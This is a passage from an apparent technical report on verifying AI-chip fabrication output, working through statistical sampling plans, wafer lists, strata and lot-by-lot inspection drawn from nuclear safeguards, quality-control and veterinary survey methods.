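The tolerance for bad items would be the easiest feature to exploit. Under the plan that allows ten, an operator could hide 400 wafers every month, enough for 144,000 accelerators a year, and still have roughly an 85% chance of passing all twelve inspections. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of MIL-STD-105, does state that an AQL gives the contractor no right to supply any defective unit. A contractor with a reputation to protect might respect that, but an operator who had already decided to cheat would consider only the odds of passing.

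The sample sizes and acceptance numbers are public, so the operator could calculate those odds as easily as the inspectors. Publishing them does less harm to a zero-acceptance plan, because hiding any number of wafers carries some risk of detection. A small violation would still probably go undetected, but the parties would have openly accepted that risk when they set the goal quantity. Inspectors can publish the sample size as long as nobody can predict which wafers they will draw.

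Switching rules allow less inspection after good results. Under the Department of Defense standard, inspectors could move to smaller samples after accepting ten batches in a row, if those batches contained few enough defects and production was steady. They had to tighten inspection if they rejected two of five or fewer consecutive batches. The new edition of ISO 2859-1 adds skip-lot inspection, in which some batches are accepted without inspection if the producer has a good record and a sound quality system. Under its final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), inspectors check two batches in five, chosen at random, after ten good ones.

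Skip-lot inspection is sensible in industry, since a process that has run well for ten batches will probably run well for the next. But a government that has complied for ten months can decide to cheat in the eleventh. If each month's output were one batch, skip-lot inspection would cut the chance of detecting 1,000 hidden wafers in a given month from 90% to 36%. If the operator knew in advance which months the inspectors would skip, it could cheat in those months with no risk of being caught by the sampling. Inspectors might reasonably reduce their effort at a fab with a long clean record, but they should then calculate the probability of detecting an operator who was waiting for them to do so.

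The industrial standards also let the inspected party run much of the inspection. The ISO draft allows the producer to be the "responsible authority" that manages the sampling. The Department of Defense standard had the contractor identify the batches and set the inspection level in its own written procedures. A fab operator with these powers could leave hidden wafers out of every batch it presented, or hand over only wafers it knew to be clean. Even honest staff are poor at picking at random. *7 CFR Part 43*, the section of the US Code of Federal Regulations on sampling farm products, warns that "ordinary haphazard choice" generally does not guarantee randomness and recommends aids such as random number tables.

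Finally, many industrial plans assume that defects arise by chance in a stable process. The Department of Defense standard bases its sampling on batches "produced in a stable environment", and ISO intends its methods for a continuing series from one producer and one process. The basic calculation does not need this assumption if inspectors draw individual wafers at random from a complete list, because the random draw makes the chance of missing 1,000 hidden wafers the same wherever the operator put them. Relying on the assumption becomes dangerous when inspectors use a few lots to judge the rest, or past months to judge the present one.

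### Standards against counterfeit parts

Some sellers deliberately deceive buyers of electronic parts, for instance by re-marking used chips as new. The main standard for detecting such deception is SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016), which applies to parts with an unknown chain of custody, among others.

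AS6171 uses zero-acceptance sampling. According to PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for accrediting test laboratories, the standard's sample sizes come from MIL-PRF-38535, with one table for batches of more than 200 parts and another for smaller ones. The laboratory stops testing when it finds a suspect part, and the customer decides whether to resume and whether to test a larger sample or the whole batch.

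The choice of tests depends on the risk. Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, describes five risk tiers based on the supplier, the part and the harm a failure could cause. In the default set of tests for the moderate tier, the laboratory looks over every part in the batch, then draws its own sample for closer examination, which includes X-ray imaging, electrical tests and opening some packages. The target for this tier is an average confidence of 65% in detecting the defects typical of counterfeits.

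That 65% is closer to an identification probability than to a detection probability. If a test recognized 65% of hidden wafers, the model fab's sample would rise from 92 to 142. Because an average can hide poor coverage of particular defects, AS6171 also requires laboratories to report which kinds of defect their tests cover poorly or not at all.

The standard is a better guide to procedure than to sample size. Its sample sizes come from quality control. A batch from a dishonest broker may be largely counterfeit, whereas the model fab's operator needs to hide only one wafer in 40. As of September 2022, AS6171 also did not cover tampered parts, meaning parts altered to behave differently from the original. Azarian reports that the standard's committee was revising the sampling plan and developing a method to check the circuit recovered from a chip for undesired behavior.

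### What inspectors can reuse

Inspectors can use the zero-acceptance tables almost unchanged. The military table gives sample sizes of 116 for a 2% LTPD and 231 for 1%. In the model fab, those levels correspond to 800 and 400 hidden wafers, for which the IAEA formula gives 115 and 230. The parties might also find it easier to agree on a published table than on a formula that one side proposed. If they wanted a complete standard, they should choose one indexed by the LTPD or limiting quality, such as ISO 2859-2, which covers isolated batches. ASTM (2008) reproduces LTPD plans that the statisticians Dodge and Romig developed for individual batches. Some of these plans allow bad items in the sample, so inspectors would need to select the zero-acceptance ones.

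Inspectors could also reuse much of the routine around sampling. The Department of Defense standard requires the contractor to keep each batch identifiable and intact in suitable storage. In a fab, a similar rule would stop wafers from leaving for packaging before the inspectors had drawn their sample and resolved any mismatch. Inspectors could also follow AS6171 in starting with quick, cheap tests and in halting testing when they find a suspect part, while someone decides whether to widen the sample. In a fab, the agreement would have to specify that decision or the inspectorate would have to make it, since the operator has an obvious interest in stopping the tests.

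Using the fab's own tests could greatly reduce the equipment inspectors need. The fab already tests each die at its probe stations, and it has microscopes and trained staff for investigating faults. Inspectors could ask the fab to rerun these tests on the sampled wafers, but the operator controls the machines and software and could make the results match the declaration. As a partial check, inspectors could mix in a few wafers they had already examined elsewhere, including some from a different product, without telling the operator which ones they were.

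## Listing the output and dividing it into strata

A sample can expose only wafers on the declared list, so inspectors have to check the list before they rely on it. Auditors have well-established ways of doing this. The methods for dividing a list into strata come from nuclear safeguards. The figures for the model fab are illustrative calculations.

### Checking the list against the factory floor

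A usable list has one entry per wafer, giving the wafer number, lot, declared product, number of good dies and current location. US rules for nuclear plants in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) require procedures to ensure that every item in the inventory is listed exactly once. They also require a cutoff for transfers and processing, so that material being moved is neither missed nor counted twice.

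Auditors check such lists in both directions. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, an auditing standard, describes tracing some items from the records to the physical stock and others from the stock to the records. The first check finds entries with no matching item, but only the second can find items missing from the list.

GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026), an audit of US Air Force equipment held by contractors, found that 31 of 68 items drawn from the Air Force's list at a site in San Antonio had errors, such as a wrong quantity or a missing item. The auditors also picked 36 items on the floor and could not trace 27 of them to the list. Six of the 27 could have matched several entries, because the list had no serial numbers. At a site in Florida, 14 of 58 listed items had already gone back to the Air Force, but only four of 38 items from the floor had faulty records.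 These look like bookkeeping failures, but an operator could produce the same pattern on purpose.

GAO does not generalize from its floor samples to everything at the sites. Fab inspectors would have a similar problem with unlisted wafers, because they can't use a list to randomly sample wafers that aren't on it. They could instead list the places where a wafer can be, such as storage shelves, machine ports and carriers, and draw from those.

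Suppose wafers spend three months in the model fab, so it holds 120,000 listed wafers at any time. If the operator started 1,000 unlisted wafers every month, about 3,000 would be in the fab at once, and inspectors would need to pick 95 wafers from the floor for a 90% chance of including one. If the operator started 1,000 unlisted wafers in only one month, inspectors would need to pick 279. Both figures assume that inspectors pick individual wafers at random across the whole fab. The larger sample might still be practical, since each check only requires reading a wafer's number and looking it up.

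An operator could respond by engraving an unlisted wafer with the number of a listed one. The copy would not be at the recorded location, which is a good reason to include locations in the list.

Inspectors can also check whether the totals add up. According to the IAEA glossary, the opening stock plus additions minus removals should equal the closing stock, and where a facility handles only countable items, such as wafers, any difference indicates a problem that needs investigating. If the model fab begins a month with 120,000 wafers in progress, starts 41,000, finishes 40,000 and scraps 1,000, it should end with 120,000. If its suppliers delivered 42,000 blank wafers that month and its store of blanks has not grown, 1,000 wafers are unaccounted for. This check does not catch wafers that the operator gets from a secret supplier or by reusing old test wafers.

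### Where to draw the boundary

A list of output is of little use if it covers only part of the site. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that an automated overhead track, or wafer bridge, links two fabs belonging to SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced logic chips. They consider the pair effectively one fab, but US export controls treated the buildings separately. One was on a US list of restricted entities, while the other could import many advanced tools because it officially ran only older processes. Patel and colleagues clearly suspect that the two buildings share more than the rules allow, but they do not document any particular wafer crossing the bridge.

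If inspectors listed only the output of the advanced building, the operator could start lots there, send them over the bridge and ship them from the other building. No sample of the advanced building's finished wafers would include those lots. Inspectors should therefore treat buildings that can exchange wafers unobserved as one fab with one list.

Company names are a poor guide to where the boundary belongs. Patel and colleagues describe an unrestricted company building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted chip maker, and McGuire (2025) told the US Congress that restrictions on named entities alone cannot keep pace. Both were discussing export controls, but an inspection agreement that named companies would have the same weakness. Where two fabs really are separate, inspectors could match lots leaving one against lots arriving at the other, as the IAEA does with nuclear shipments.

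Linked sites also make "borrowing" possible, which is the IAEA's term for moving material temporarily between facilities so that inspectors count it twice. A fab that could not show inspectors a listed wafer might borrow a similar one from a linked site. The IAEA counters borrowing by inspecting both facilities at the same time or within a short period. Its inspectors can also return throughout a plant's life to confirm that the layout still matches the declared design. Inspectors in a fab would look for new bridges, doors and machines.

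The boundary must also include wafers that the fab does not count as output. If the model fab processed another 2,000 test and engineering wafers a month and inspectors ignored them, the operator could put accelerators on half of them and reach the goal quantity with no risk that sampling would detect them. If inspectors made these wafers a separate stratum, the IAEA formula would require a sample of only five. With accelerators on half the wafers in the stratum, that sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one wafer with accelerators.

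The IAEA's "retained waste" category covers material that leaves a plant's inventory but stays on site under safeguards. A fab could treat scrapped wafers the same way and keep them in a sealed store.

Work in progress is harder to sample, because an unfinished wafer shows only the layers printed so far. Inspectors could take a dated list of unfinished lots and require that each one later be accounted for as finished, scrapped or still in progress. A lot that stayed on hold for months would need an explanation. An older version of the auditing standard *ISA 501* has auditors consider how a company handles stock that moves between areas, or enters or leaves around the cutoff date. A fab runs day and night, so inspectors would have to set the cutoff at a specific time in the production software's log and check the floor soon after.

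### What each division buys

Once inspectors have a credible list, they can divide it into strata by product, process flow or the set of machines that made the wafers.

Dividing the list does not in itself reduce the number of tests. If inspectors split the model fab's 40,000 wafers into four equal strata and looked for 1,000 hidden wafers in each, they would draw 23 from each stratum, or 92 in all, the same as without strata. Very fine divisions require more tests because of rounding. With 40 strata of 1,000 wafers, each stratum would need 2.3 wafers, rounded up to three, for a total of 120.

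Dividing the output by product makes mismatches easier to spot. All the wafers in a stratum should show the same pattern and number of dies, so inspectors need only one reference image for each stratum.

Dividing by process flow helps when some processes yield more good dies than others. In a nuclear plant, someone who diverts material removes what an item was declared to contain, so the declared mass determines how many items they must falsify. In a fab, a hidden wafer carries something other than the declared product, so what matters is how many good accelerator dies the process could put on a wafer. For example, a wafer declared as phone chips may have several hundred dies on the list, but if it secretly carries accelerators, it will have about 30 good ones.

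Suppose the model fab runs three versions of its process with different yields:

| Process version | Wafers a month | Good accelerator dies on a hidden wafer | Hidden wafers needed for 30,000 dies | Sample for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 10,000 | 40 | 750 | 31 |
| Main | 20,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 46 |
| New | 10,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 16 |

The total is 93 wafers a month. If inspectors instead drew 92 at random from the whole list, an operator who used only the established process would cut the detection probability to 82%. To restore it to 90% without strata, inspectors would have to draw 123 wafers a month, 30 more than with strata.

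Dividing by machines can save more effort, because some machines cannot make an advanced accelerator at all. If 24,000 of the model fab's wafers came from such machines, inspectors could concentrate on the other 16,000 and draw 37. But they would have to be right about what the machines can make. If they drew only five wafers from the 24,000 and the operator had found a way to put all 1,000 hidden wafers there, they would have a 19% chance of drawing a hidden one. It would be more cautious to draw the full 56 wafers that the formula gives for that stratum and save effort by using a quicker test. A glance through a microscope might be enough to tell a large accelerator die from the small, coarse chips that the stratum should contain.

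### Splitting the hidden wafers among strata

An operator could hide parts of the goal quantity in several strata. Each stratum's sample is large enough to detect the whole goal quantity, so it is more likely to miss a fraction of it. The IAEA (1982) manual proves that this isn't a serious weakness.

Let M be the goal quantity in dies and β the accepted chance of a miss. Stratum k has N_k wafers, and a hidden wafer in it carries x_k good dies. Hiding the whole goal quantity there would take M/x_k wafers, so the IAEA formula gives a sample of

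n_k = N_k(1 − β^(x_k/M))

The share of the stratum that inspectors leave unsampled, 1 − n_k/N_k, is therefore β^(x_k/M). This is also the chance that any one hidden wafer escapes the draw. If the operator hides M_k dies in the stratum, that takes M_k/x_k wafers. The chance that all of them escape is β^(x_k/M) multiplied by itself M_k/x_k times, and x_k cancels:

chance of a miss in stratum k = β^(M_k/M)

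To escape detection, the operator must escape in every stratum, so the overall chance of a miss is the product of the chances for each stratum. The exponents M_k/M add up to 1 because the amounts M_k sum to M, so this product is β. In the three-process example, an operator who hid 10,000 dies in each stratum would have about a 46% chance of escaping in any given stratum, but only a 10% chance of escaping in all three.

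The IAEA manual illustrates this with the same fuel plant. The 12,000 stored items from its earlier example are now stratum 1 of seven. The goal quantity and β remain 1,500 kg of uranium and 0.05. The last three columns show how much a diverter takes from each stratum under three strategies.

| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Sample | Strategy 1 (kg) | Strategy 2 (kg) | Strategy 3 (kg) |
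|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 400 | 760 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.43 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| **Overall chance of a miss** | | | | 0.0443 | 0.0494 | 0.0430 |

Under the first strategy, the diverter has at least a 30% chance of escaping detection in each stratum but only a 4.4% chance of escaping in all of them. The manual appears to have a small error, because its miss chances for strata 5 and 7 correspond to 4 kg per item instead of the 5 kg it lists. With 5 kg, the overall chances of escaping are 0.0466, 0.0494 and 0.0485, all still below 0.05.

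Strata 1 and 2 have almost equal samples because each holds about 240 tonnes of uranium, even though stratum 2 contains four times as many items. As long as the goal quantity is a small part of the total, the formula divides the sample roughly in proportion to the amount of material in each stratum. A game-theoretic calculation in the manual gives nearly the same division.

The result depends on inspectors sampling every stratum independently and treating a hidden wafer in any of them as a detection for the whole fab. If the goal quantity applied to a whole country, inspectors could also treat each fab as one or more strata and size every sample to catch the full 30,000 dies. A government would then not reduce its chance of being detected by spreading its hidden wafers over five fabs.

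### Wafers of unequal value

Wafers in the same stratum can still differ in yield. In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) note that the IAEA assumes items in a stratum are equal, which is generally wrong to some extent, and they derive adjusted sample sizes for one diversion strategy. Norman and colleagues treat each item's mass as random, so the number of items a diverter must falsify and the sample size needed to find them both vary by chance.

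The number of wafers an operator must hide depends on whether it can choose the best ones. An operator who starts 1,000 hidden wafers does not know how each will turn out, so the good and bad ones will largely average out. One who waits for the probe test and then relabels wafers can pick those with the highest yields. If good dies per wafer follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 8, an operator taking the best wafers from the whole month's output would need only about 600 to get the same number of good dies. Inspectors would then need to sample 92 wafers for a 75% chance of including at least one hidden wafer, or 154 for a 90% chance.

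Inspectors could avoid most of this increase by sampling in proportion to size, so that a wafer with 50 good dies is five times as likely to be drawn as one with ten. The chance of drawing a hidden wafer then depends on the share of good dies that are hidden, 2.5% in this example, not on how many wafers contain them. About 91 draws would be enough. GAO's *Financial Management* similarly argued that US military depots would measure accuracy more meaningfully if their samples took more account of the dollar value of items.

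Proportional sampling relies on yields that the operator reports. If the operator declared ten good dies on each of the 600 hidden wafers, which actually have about 50, proportional sampling would mostly avoid them, and the detection probability would fall to about 37%, half that of a plain random draw. Inspectors should sample in proportion to size only if they can verify the sizes, for instance by watching the probe test. Otherwise it seems safer to give every wafer an equal chance of selection and draw more of them.

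### When the operator writes the labels

Strata have the same vulnerability, because product names, process codes and labels such as "engineering" or "scrap" come from the operator. Geist says that the IAEA and the operator should cooperate in defining strata. That is sensible, since the operator knows the plant best, but in a fab the inspectors should have the final say, because an operator who knew that inspectors sampled one category lightly would have an incentive to move hidden wafers into it.

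Labels can also go out of date, so a stratum that inspectors rightly classed as harmless might not be harmless a year later. Hua Hong, a Chinese company known for more basic chips, is reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's contracts for Huawei's advanced AI chips, according to FDD (2026), a US think tank. TrendForce, reporting on American restrictions on chip-making equipment for Hua Hong, mentions suppliers to facilities being retooled for more advanced production.

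Where possible, inspectors should build strata from features they can check, such as which building a wafer is in, which machines are there and the measurements of its dies, rather than from process codes, which they can't see. They should treat a wafer found in the wrong stratum as a mismatch to investigate, even if its chips are permitted. They should also compare the size of each stratum from month to month. If the number of engineering wafers doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, the formula would raise the sample from five to ten, but inspectors should also ask why the fab suddenly needed so many. They should freeze the labels together with the list so that the operator can't change any label after the draw.

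If inspectors can't verify a division at all, they can drop it and plan for the highest yield anywhere in the fab. In the three-process example, they would then draw 123 wafers a month instead of 93. The 30 extra tests may well take less effort than a long argument over whether the labels are true.

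## Drawing lots, then wafers, then dies

The sample sizes so far assume that inspectors draw individual wafers from the whole list. In a fab, wafers sit in lots of 25, and someone has to fetch and open a lot's carrier to examine any wafer in it. Opening a few lots and checking every wafer in them would be convenient, but in the model fab this could cut the chance of detection from 90% to 10%.

In cluster sampling, inspectors draw whole groups, or clusters, at random instead of single items. A lot is one such cluster. In multi-stage sampling, they draw groups and then sample within each one, for example by choosing lots, then wafers from those lots, then dies on those wafers. Both methods are well established in survey statistics and veterinary medicine, and nuclear inspectors use them too. The figures for the model fab are illustrative calculations. The advice on dies is based on how fabs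 print chips, not on any tested inspection plan.

### Many lots or few

Suppose the operator has hidden 1,000 wafers by filling 40 of the month's 1,600 lots with them. Any wafer from one of these 40 lots exposes it, so inspectors gain nothing by checking more than one wafer per lot. If they draw 90 lots at random and take one wafer from each, they have about a 90% chance of detecting the hidden production. If they instead draw four lots and check all 25 wafers in each, they examine 100 wafers but have only about a 10% chance.

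If the operator instead spreads the same 1,000 wafers over 1,000 lots, one to a lot, an inspector who draws a lot has a 62.5% chance of picking one that contains a hidden wafer, and then a 4% chance of picking that wafer among the lot's 25. The product is 2.5%, the same as the chance of drawing one of the 40 full lots. Inspecting one wafer from each of 90 lots therefore still gives a detection probability of about 90%.

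The table compares four samples of similar size, assuming a perfect test.

| Sample | Wafers tested | Detection if 40 lots are full of hidden wafers | Detection if 1,000 lots hold one hidden wafer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wafer from each of 90 lots | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 wafers from each of 45 lots | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 5 wafers from each of 18 lots | 90 | 37% | 91% |
| All 25 wafers from 4 lots | 100 | 10% | 98% |

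Checking whole lots works very well if the operator has spread the hidden wafers thinly across many lots. But inspectors do not know how the operator has placed them, and an operator who knew that inspectors checked whole lots would put the hidden wafers in as few lots as possible.

Nuclear inspectors face the same temptation, because plants store containers together on shelves and in cabinets. *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification and Determination of the SNM* (Piepel and Brouns, 1982), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a store of 100 items, ten of them falsified. A random sample of 20 items has a 90% chance of including a falsified one. If the items sit in ten cabinets of ten and the diverter empties one cabinet, inspectors who choose two whole cabinets also check 20 items, but have only a 20% chance of picking the empty one.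 If the items sat in 50 cabinets of two and the diverter emptied five, inspectors who chose ten cabinets would have a 69% chance of picking at least one empty one.

Piepel and Brouns add that a diverter may not want to empty a whole cabinet if other checks would easily reveal such a concentrated loss. Fab inspectors could not rely on that deterrent, because a lot full of undeclared chips looks like any other lot from the outside.

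### How alike the wafers in a lot are

Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which describes how much more alike two wafers from the same lot are than two wafers from anywhere in the output. ρ is 1 if every lot is either entirely hidden or entirely clean, and 0 if one wafer's status doesn't help predict the status of others in its lot. If 1,000 lots hold one hidden wafer each, ρ is slightly negative, at −0.026, because finding a hidden wafer rules out another in the same lot.

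The design effect shows how much this overlap costs. It is the variance of an estimate from a cluster sample, divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. If inspectors take m wafers from each lot,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of wafers by the design effect gives the size of an equally informative simple random sample. When inspectors check whole lots that are each entirely hidden or entirely clean, m is 25 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 25 and 100 wafers give only as much information as four wafers drawn by simple random sampling. When they take one wafer per lot, m − 1 is zero, so the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ.

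In an ordinary survey, statisticians can estimate ρ from earlier data. Fab inspectors can't do this for hidden wafers, because the operator decides where to put them and can make ρ high or low from one month to the next.

The design effect describes the accuracy of averages, so it is only a rough guide to detection. If the operator put five hidden wafers in each of 200 lots, ρ is about 0.15. A sample of five wafers from each of 18 lots then has a design effect of 1.6, which suggests a detection probability of about 76%, but the true probability is 81%.

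The measure is more directly useful for estimating a quantity such as average yield. The wafers in a lot usually go through the same machines at about the same time, so their yields are likely to be similar. ASTM (1987) covers a comparable nuclear problem: how many containers to sample, how many samples to take from each container and how many times to analyze each sample. Those choices resemble the choice of lots, wafers and dies, but the standard is designed to minimize random error in a measured total, and a plan that does this well can still be poor at finding a few hidden items.

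### The detection formula for two stages

Inspectors can calculate the chance of detection by treating each lot as a single item and the check of its wafers as an imperfect test of that item. Let L be the number of lots on the list, A the number that contain hidden wafers, and k the number that inspectors draw. Let h be the chance that inspectors who draw an affected lot recognize at least one hidden wafer in it.

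Inspectors draw any given affected lot with probability k/L and then recognize it with probability h, so it escapes with probability 1 − hk/L. For the inspection to miss the violation, all A lots must escape:

chance of a miss ≤ (1 − hk/L)^A

As in the single-stage case, setting this limit equal to β, the accepted chance of a miss, gives the number of lots to draw:

k = (L/h)(1 − β^(1/A)), rounded up

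This is the IAEA formula applied to lots and divided by h. The same kind of calculation within one lot gives h. If an affected lot has d hidden wafers out of 25 and inspectors take one, h is d/25 times the probability that the test identifies a hidden wafer. If they take several, h is one minus the chance that they recognize no hidden wafers.

With 40 full lots and a perfect test, h is 1 and the formula gives 90 lots. With one hidden wafer in each of 1,000 lots, h is 0.04 and the formula gives 92 lots.

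The IAEA glossary lists two-stage plans for items inside containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets, among the agency's common sampling plans, but gives no sample sizes. Veterinary surveys are a better source of worked examples, because governments often have to show trading partners that a disease is absent from their herds. *Analysis of sampling strategies to substantiate freedom from disease in large areas* compares two-stage plans for diseases that affect few herds but a fairly large share of the animals in each.

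Kopacka's *FFD* describes software for planning such surveys and gives an example with 15,000 herds of up to 300 animals. The survey must have a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 0.2% of herds (30) are infected. In an infected herd, 20% of the animals have the disease, and the test detects 90% of those. For at least a 70% chance of detecting an infected herd, inspectors need to test at most seven of its animals. They must then visit 2,036 herds. The formula above gives 2,037 because it uses a limit in place of the exact probability.

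The 70% figure is a free choice. Raising it means sampling more animals per herd but fewer herds, and lowering it does the reverse, with the same overall chance of detection.

A survey that finds no disease does not prove that there is none, just as a clean sample of wafers does not prove that the rest have no defects. Proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, according to the documentation for epiR, another package for planning these surveys.

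### Why one wafer per lot is the safe default

Sampling one wafer per lot works wherever the operator puts the hidden wafers, not just for the two placements in the table. If the lots are of equal size, a random wafer from a random lot has a 2.5% chance of being one of the 1,000 hidden ones. Drawing a different lot each time never lowers the chance of detection, by Maclaurin's inequality, a standard result about averages. The chance of a miss after n lots therefore never exceeds 0.975^n. This limit is just over 10% for 90 lots and just under 10% for 91, so sampling one wafer from each of 91 lots guarantees at least a 90% chance of detection.

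Drawing wafers at random from the full list is almost the same as drawing lots first. If inspectors drew 92 of the 40,000 wafers this way, the wafers would come from about 90 different lots on average. Inspectors can therefore use whichever method is easier to run. If they draw lots first, they need wafer-level details only for the lots they draw, although the operator should have to commit to those details before the draw.

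The rule needs adjusting if lots differ in size. Suppose the operator kept its 40 hidden lots full but split the other 39,000 wafers into lots of ten. The list would then have 3,940 lots, and 90 lots drawn with equal chances would have only about a 60% chance of including a hidden one. Inspectors can prevent this by making each lot's chance of selection proportional to its number of wafers, so that every wafer is equally likely to be drawn. They can easily check how many wafers a carrier holds, whereas declared yields are harder to check.

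Veterinary inspectors deal with much larger differences in size. Kopacka uses data on 15,287 herds of between 1 and 249 sheep to compare two plans that each aim for at most a 5% chance of missing the disease. One adjusts the number of animals tested to the size of the herd, so that the chance of recognizing an infected herd is at least 70%. It needs 2,011 herds. The other tests seven animals from every herd, or all of them if there are fewer than seven, and needs 1,630 herds. In 2,000 simulated samples of each kind, the chance of a miss was about 3% with the adjusted number and varied slightly around 5% with the fixed one. The adjusted plan exceeds the target because inspectors can't test a fraction of an animal. Rounding up raises the average chance of recognizing an infected herd from the intended 70% to 81%, but the number of herds is still based on 70%.

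### When to take more than one wafer

Veterinary surveys test several animals from each herd because visiting farms is expensive. Testing only one animal per herd, the survey of 15,000 herds would need to visit about 7,900 of them. Testing up to seven per herd reduces this to 2,036 herds but can require as many as 14,252 tests. This saves money whenever visiting a farm costs more than about one test. Ausvet's online calculator, *2-Stage surveys for demonstration of freedom*, finds the cheapest combination of clusters and units per cluster for a required chance of detection.

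Fab inspectors should be wary of copying this approach. Testing more animals helps because most animals in an infected herd are healthy, so a single test would probably miss the disease. Biology largely determines how many animals in a herd catch a disease, whereas a fab's operator decides how many hidden wafers go into a lot. If inspectors similarly assumed that 20% of the wafers in an affected lot were hidden, they would calculate a sample of 26 lots with five wafers from each. That sample would have less than a 50% chance of detection if the operator had instead filled 40 whole lots with hidden wafers.

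If the operator may have filled whole lots with hidden wafers, inspectors with a perfect test must open about 90 lots, however many wafers they take from each. Taking more wafers per lot can reduce that number if the test makes random mistakes. Suppose the test recognizes a hidden wafer 80% of the time, with independent errors on different wafers. Inspectors who took one wafer per lot would need about 114 lots. With two wafers per lot, they would recognize a full hidden lot 96% of the time and need about 94 lots, but they would have to test 188 wafers. The second plan requires 20 fewer lot openings but 74 more tests, so it is cheaper only if opening a lot costs at least roughly four times as much as testing a wafer.

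If the test is cheap, it can also be worth taking extra wafers once a lot is open. If inspectors took two wafers instead of one from each of 90 lots, their chance of detecting 1,000 hidden wafers spread one to a lot would rise from 90% to 99%. Their chance of detecting 40 full lots would stay at 90%, so the extra wafers cannot replace any of the 90 lots.

Inspectors can probably get to a chosen item more easily in a modern fab than in a nuclear store. According to Piepel and Brouns, nuclear records often show only which cabinet or shelf holds an item, so inspectors have to search half of it on average. Where a cabinet or shelf holds more than about five to ten items, the search can take much of the inspection time. In a fab, automated vehicles can bring a carrier to the inspectors, each wafer has its own slot, and a sorting machine can lift out the right one. The delay to the lot may be a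 bigger problem, which inspectors could reduce by sampling finished wafers that are already waiting in a store.

### How many dies to examine

Once inspectors have a wafer, they must decide how much of it to examine. A lithography machine projects the mask onto one rectangle of the wafer, called an exposure field, then moves the wafer and prints the next field. A field is at most 26 mm by 33 mm on most current machines. If the fab used the same masks for every field, each field carries the same circuits, so inspectors can identify the wafer's circuits by examining one complete field.

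A large accelerator die nearly fills a field, so the model fab's wafers can have 60 fields with one die in each. If the fab printed a wafer with one set of masks, a single die is enough to identify the wafer. This also holds for phone chips, where a field might contain ten dies, if they are all copies of one design.

Chip designers sometimes put several designs on one mask, often for prototypes, to split the high cost of the masks. If a field contains six designs and one is undeclared, a randomly chosen die has only a one in six chance of being that one. Inspectors need to examine all six positions within one field, because the same position in six different fields would show them the same design six times. A large accelerator leaves little room in the field for anything else, so shared masks matter mostly for products built from smaller dies.

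A fab can also use different masks on different parts of a wafer. Changing masks partway through slows production, so an honest fab has little reason to do it for a high-volume product, but an operator could do it to surround undeclared chips with declared ones, and one field would then no longer represent the rest. The table shows how many randomly chosen fields, out of 60 on a wafer, inspectors must examine for at least a 90% chance of including one with undeclared chips.

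| Fields with undeclared dies | Fields to examine |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 19 |
| 1 | 54 |

Inspectors don't need a 90% chance of detection on every wafer, however, because an operator that puts fewer undeclared dies on each wafer has to use more wafers. An operator that used half the fields on each wafer would need 2,000 wafers to reach the goal quantity. An inspector would then have a 5% chance of drawing an affected wafer and a 50% chance of choosing an undeclared field on it. The combined chance is again 2.5%, so checking one random field on one wafer from each of 91 lots would still give a 90% chance of detection.

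That calculation assumes dies work equally often everywhere on the wafer, but dies near the edge tend to fail more often. If 75% of the inner 30 dies work and only 25% of the outer 30 do, an operator who used only the inner fields could reach the goal quantity with 1,333 wafers. Examining one random field on each of 91 wafers would give a detection probability of 78%. Examining two fields per wafer would restore it to 90%.

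Two complete fields per wafer, at random positions, therefore seem a reasonable minimum where inspectors can't rule out mixed masks. Where designs share a mask, inspectors should check every die position in both fields. The field positions must be unpredictable. If inspectors always looked at the center of the wafer, the operator could print the declared product there and something else in the other fields.

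A photograph of the whole wafer would also help. It would show whether some dies differ in size or layout from the rest, and inspectors could then examine one field of each visible kind. The photograph might not reveal an undeclared die with the same size and general appearance as the declared one, so inspectors would still need to examine random fields closely.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with spent fuel, because someone could remove a few fuel pins from an assembly and leave the rest. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, published in the bulletin of the European safeguards research association ESARDA, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) calculate samples for a pond with 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a diverter could empty four assemblies or take one pin from each of 384. Inspectors measure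 whole assemblies and do not draw pins from them, so the plan is not strictly two-stage.

For a 90% chance of detection, Krieger and colleagues calculate that inspectors would need to measure 1,094 assemblies. They would measure 379 with an imaging instrument that can detect a single missing pin, 543 with a camera that detects the loss of at least 30% of the pins, and 172 with a simple viewer that detects only a completely emptied assembly. The measurements would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. For a 50% chance of detection, the total falls to 398 assemblies and the time to 17 hours.

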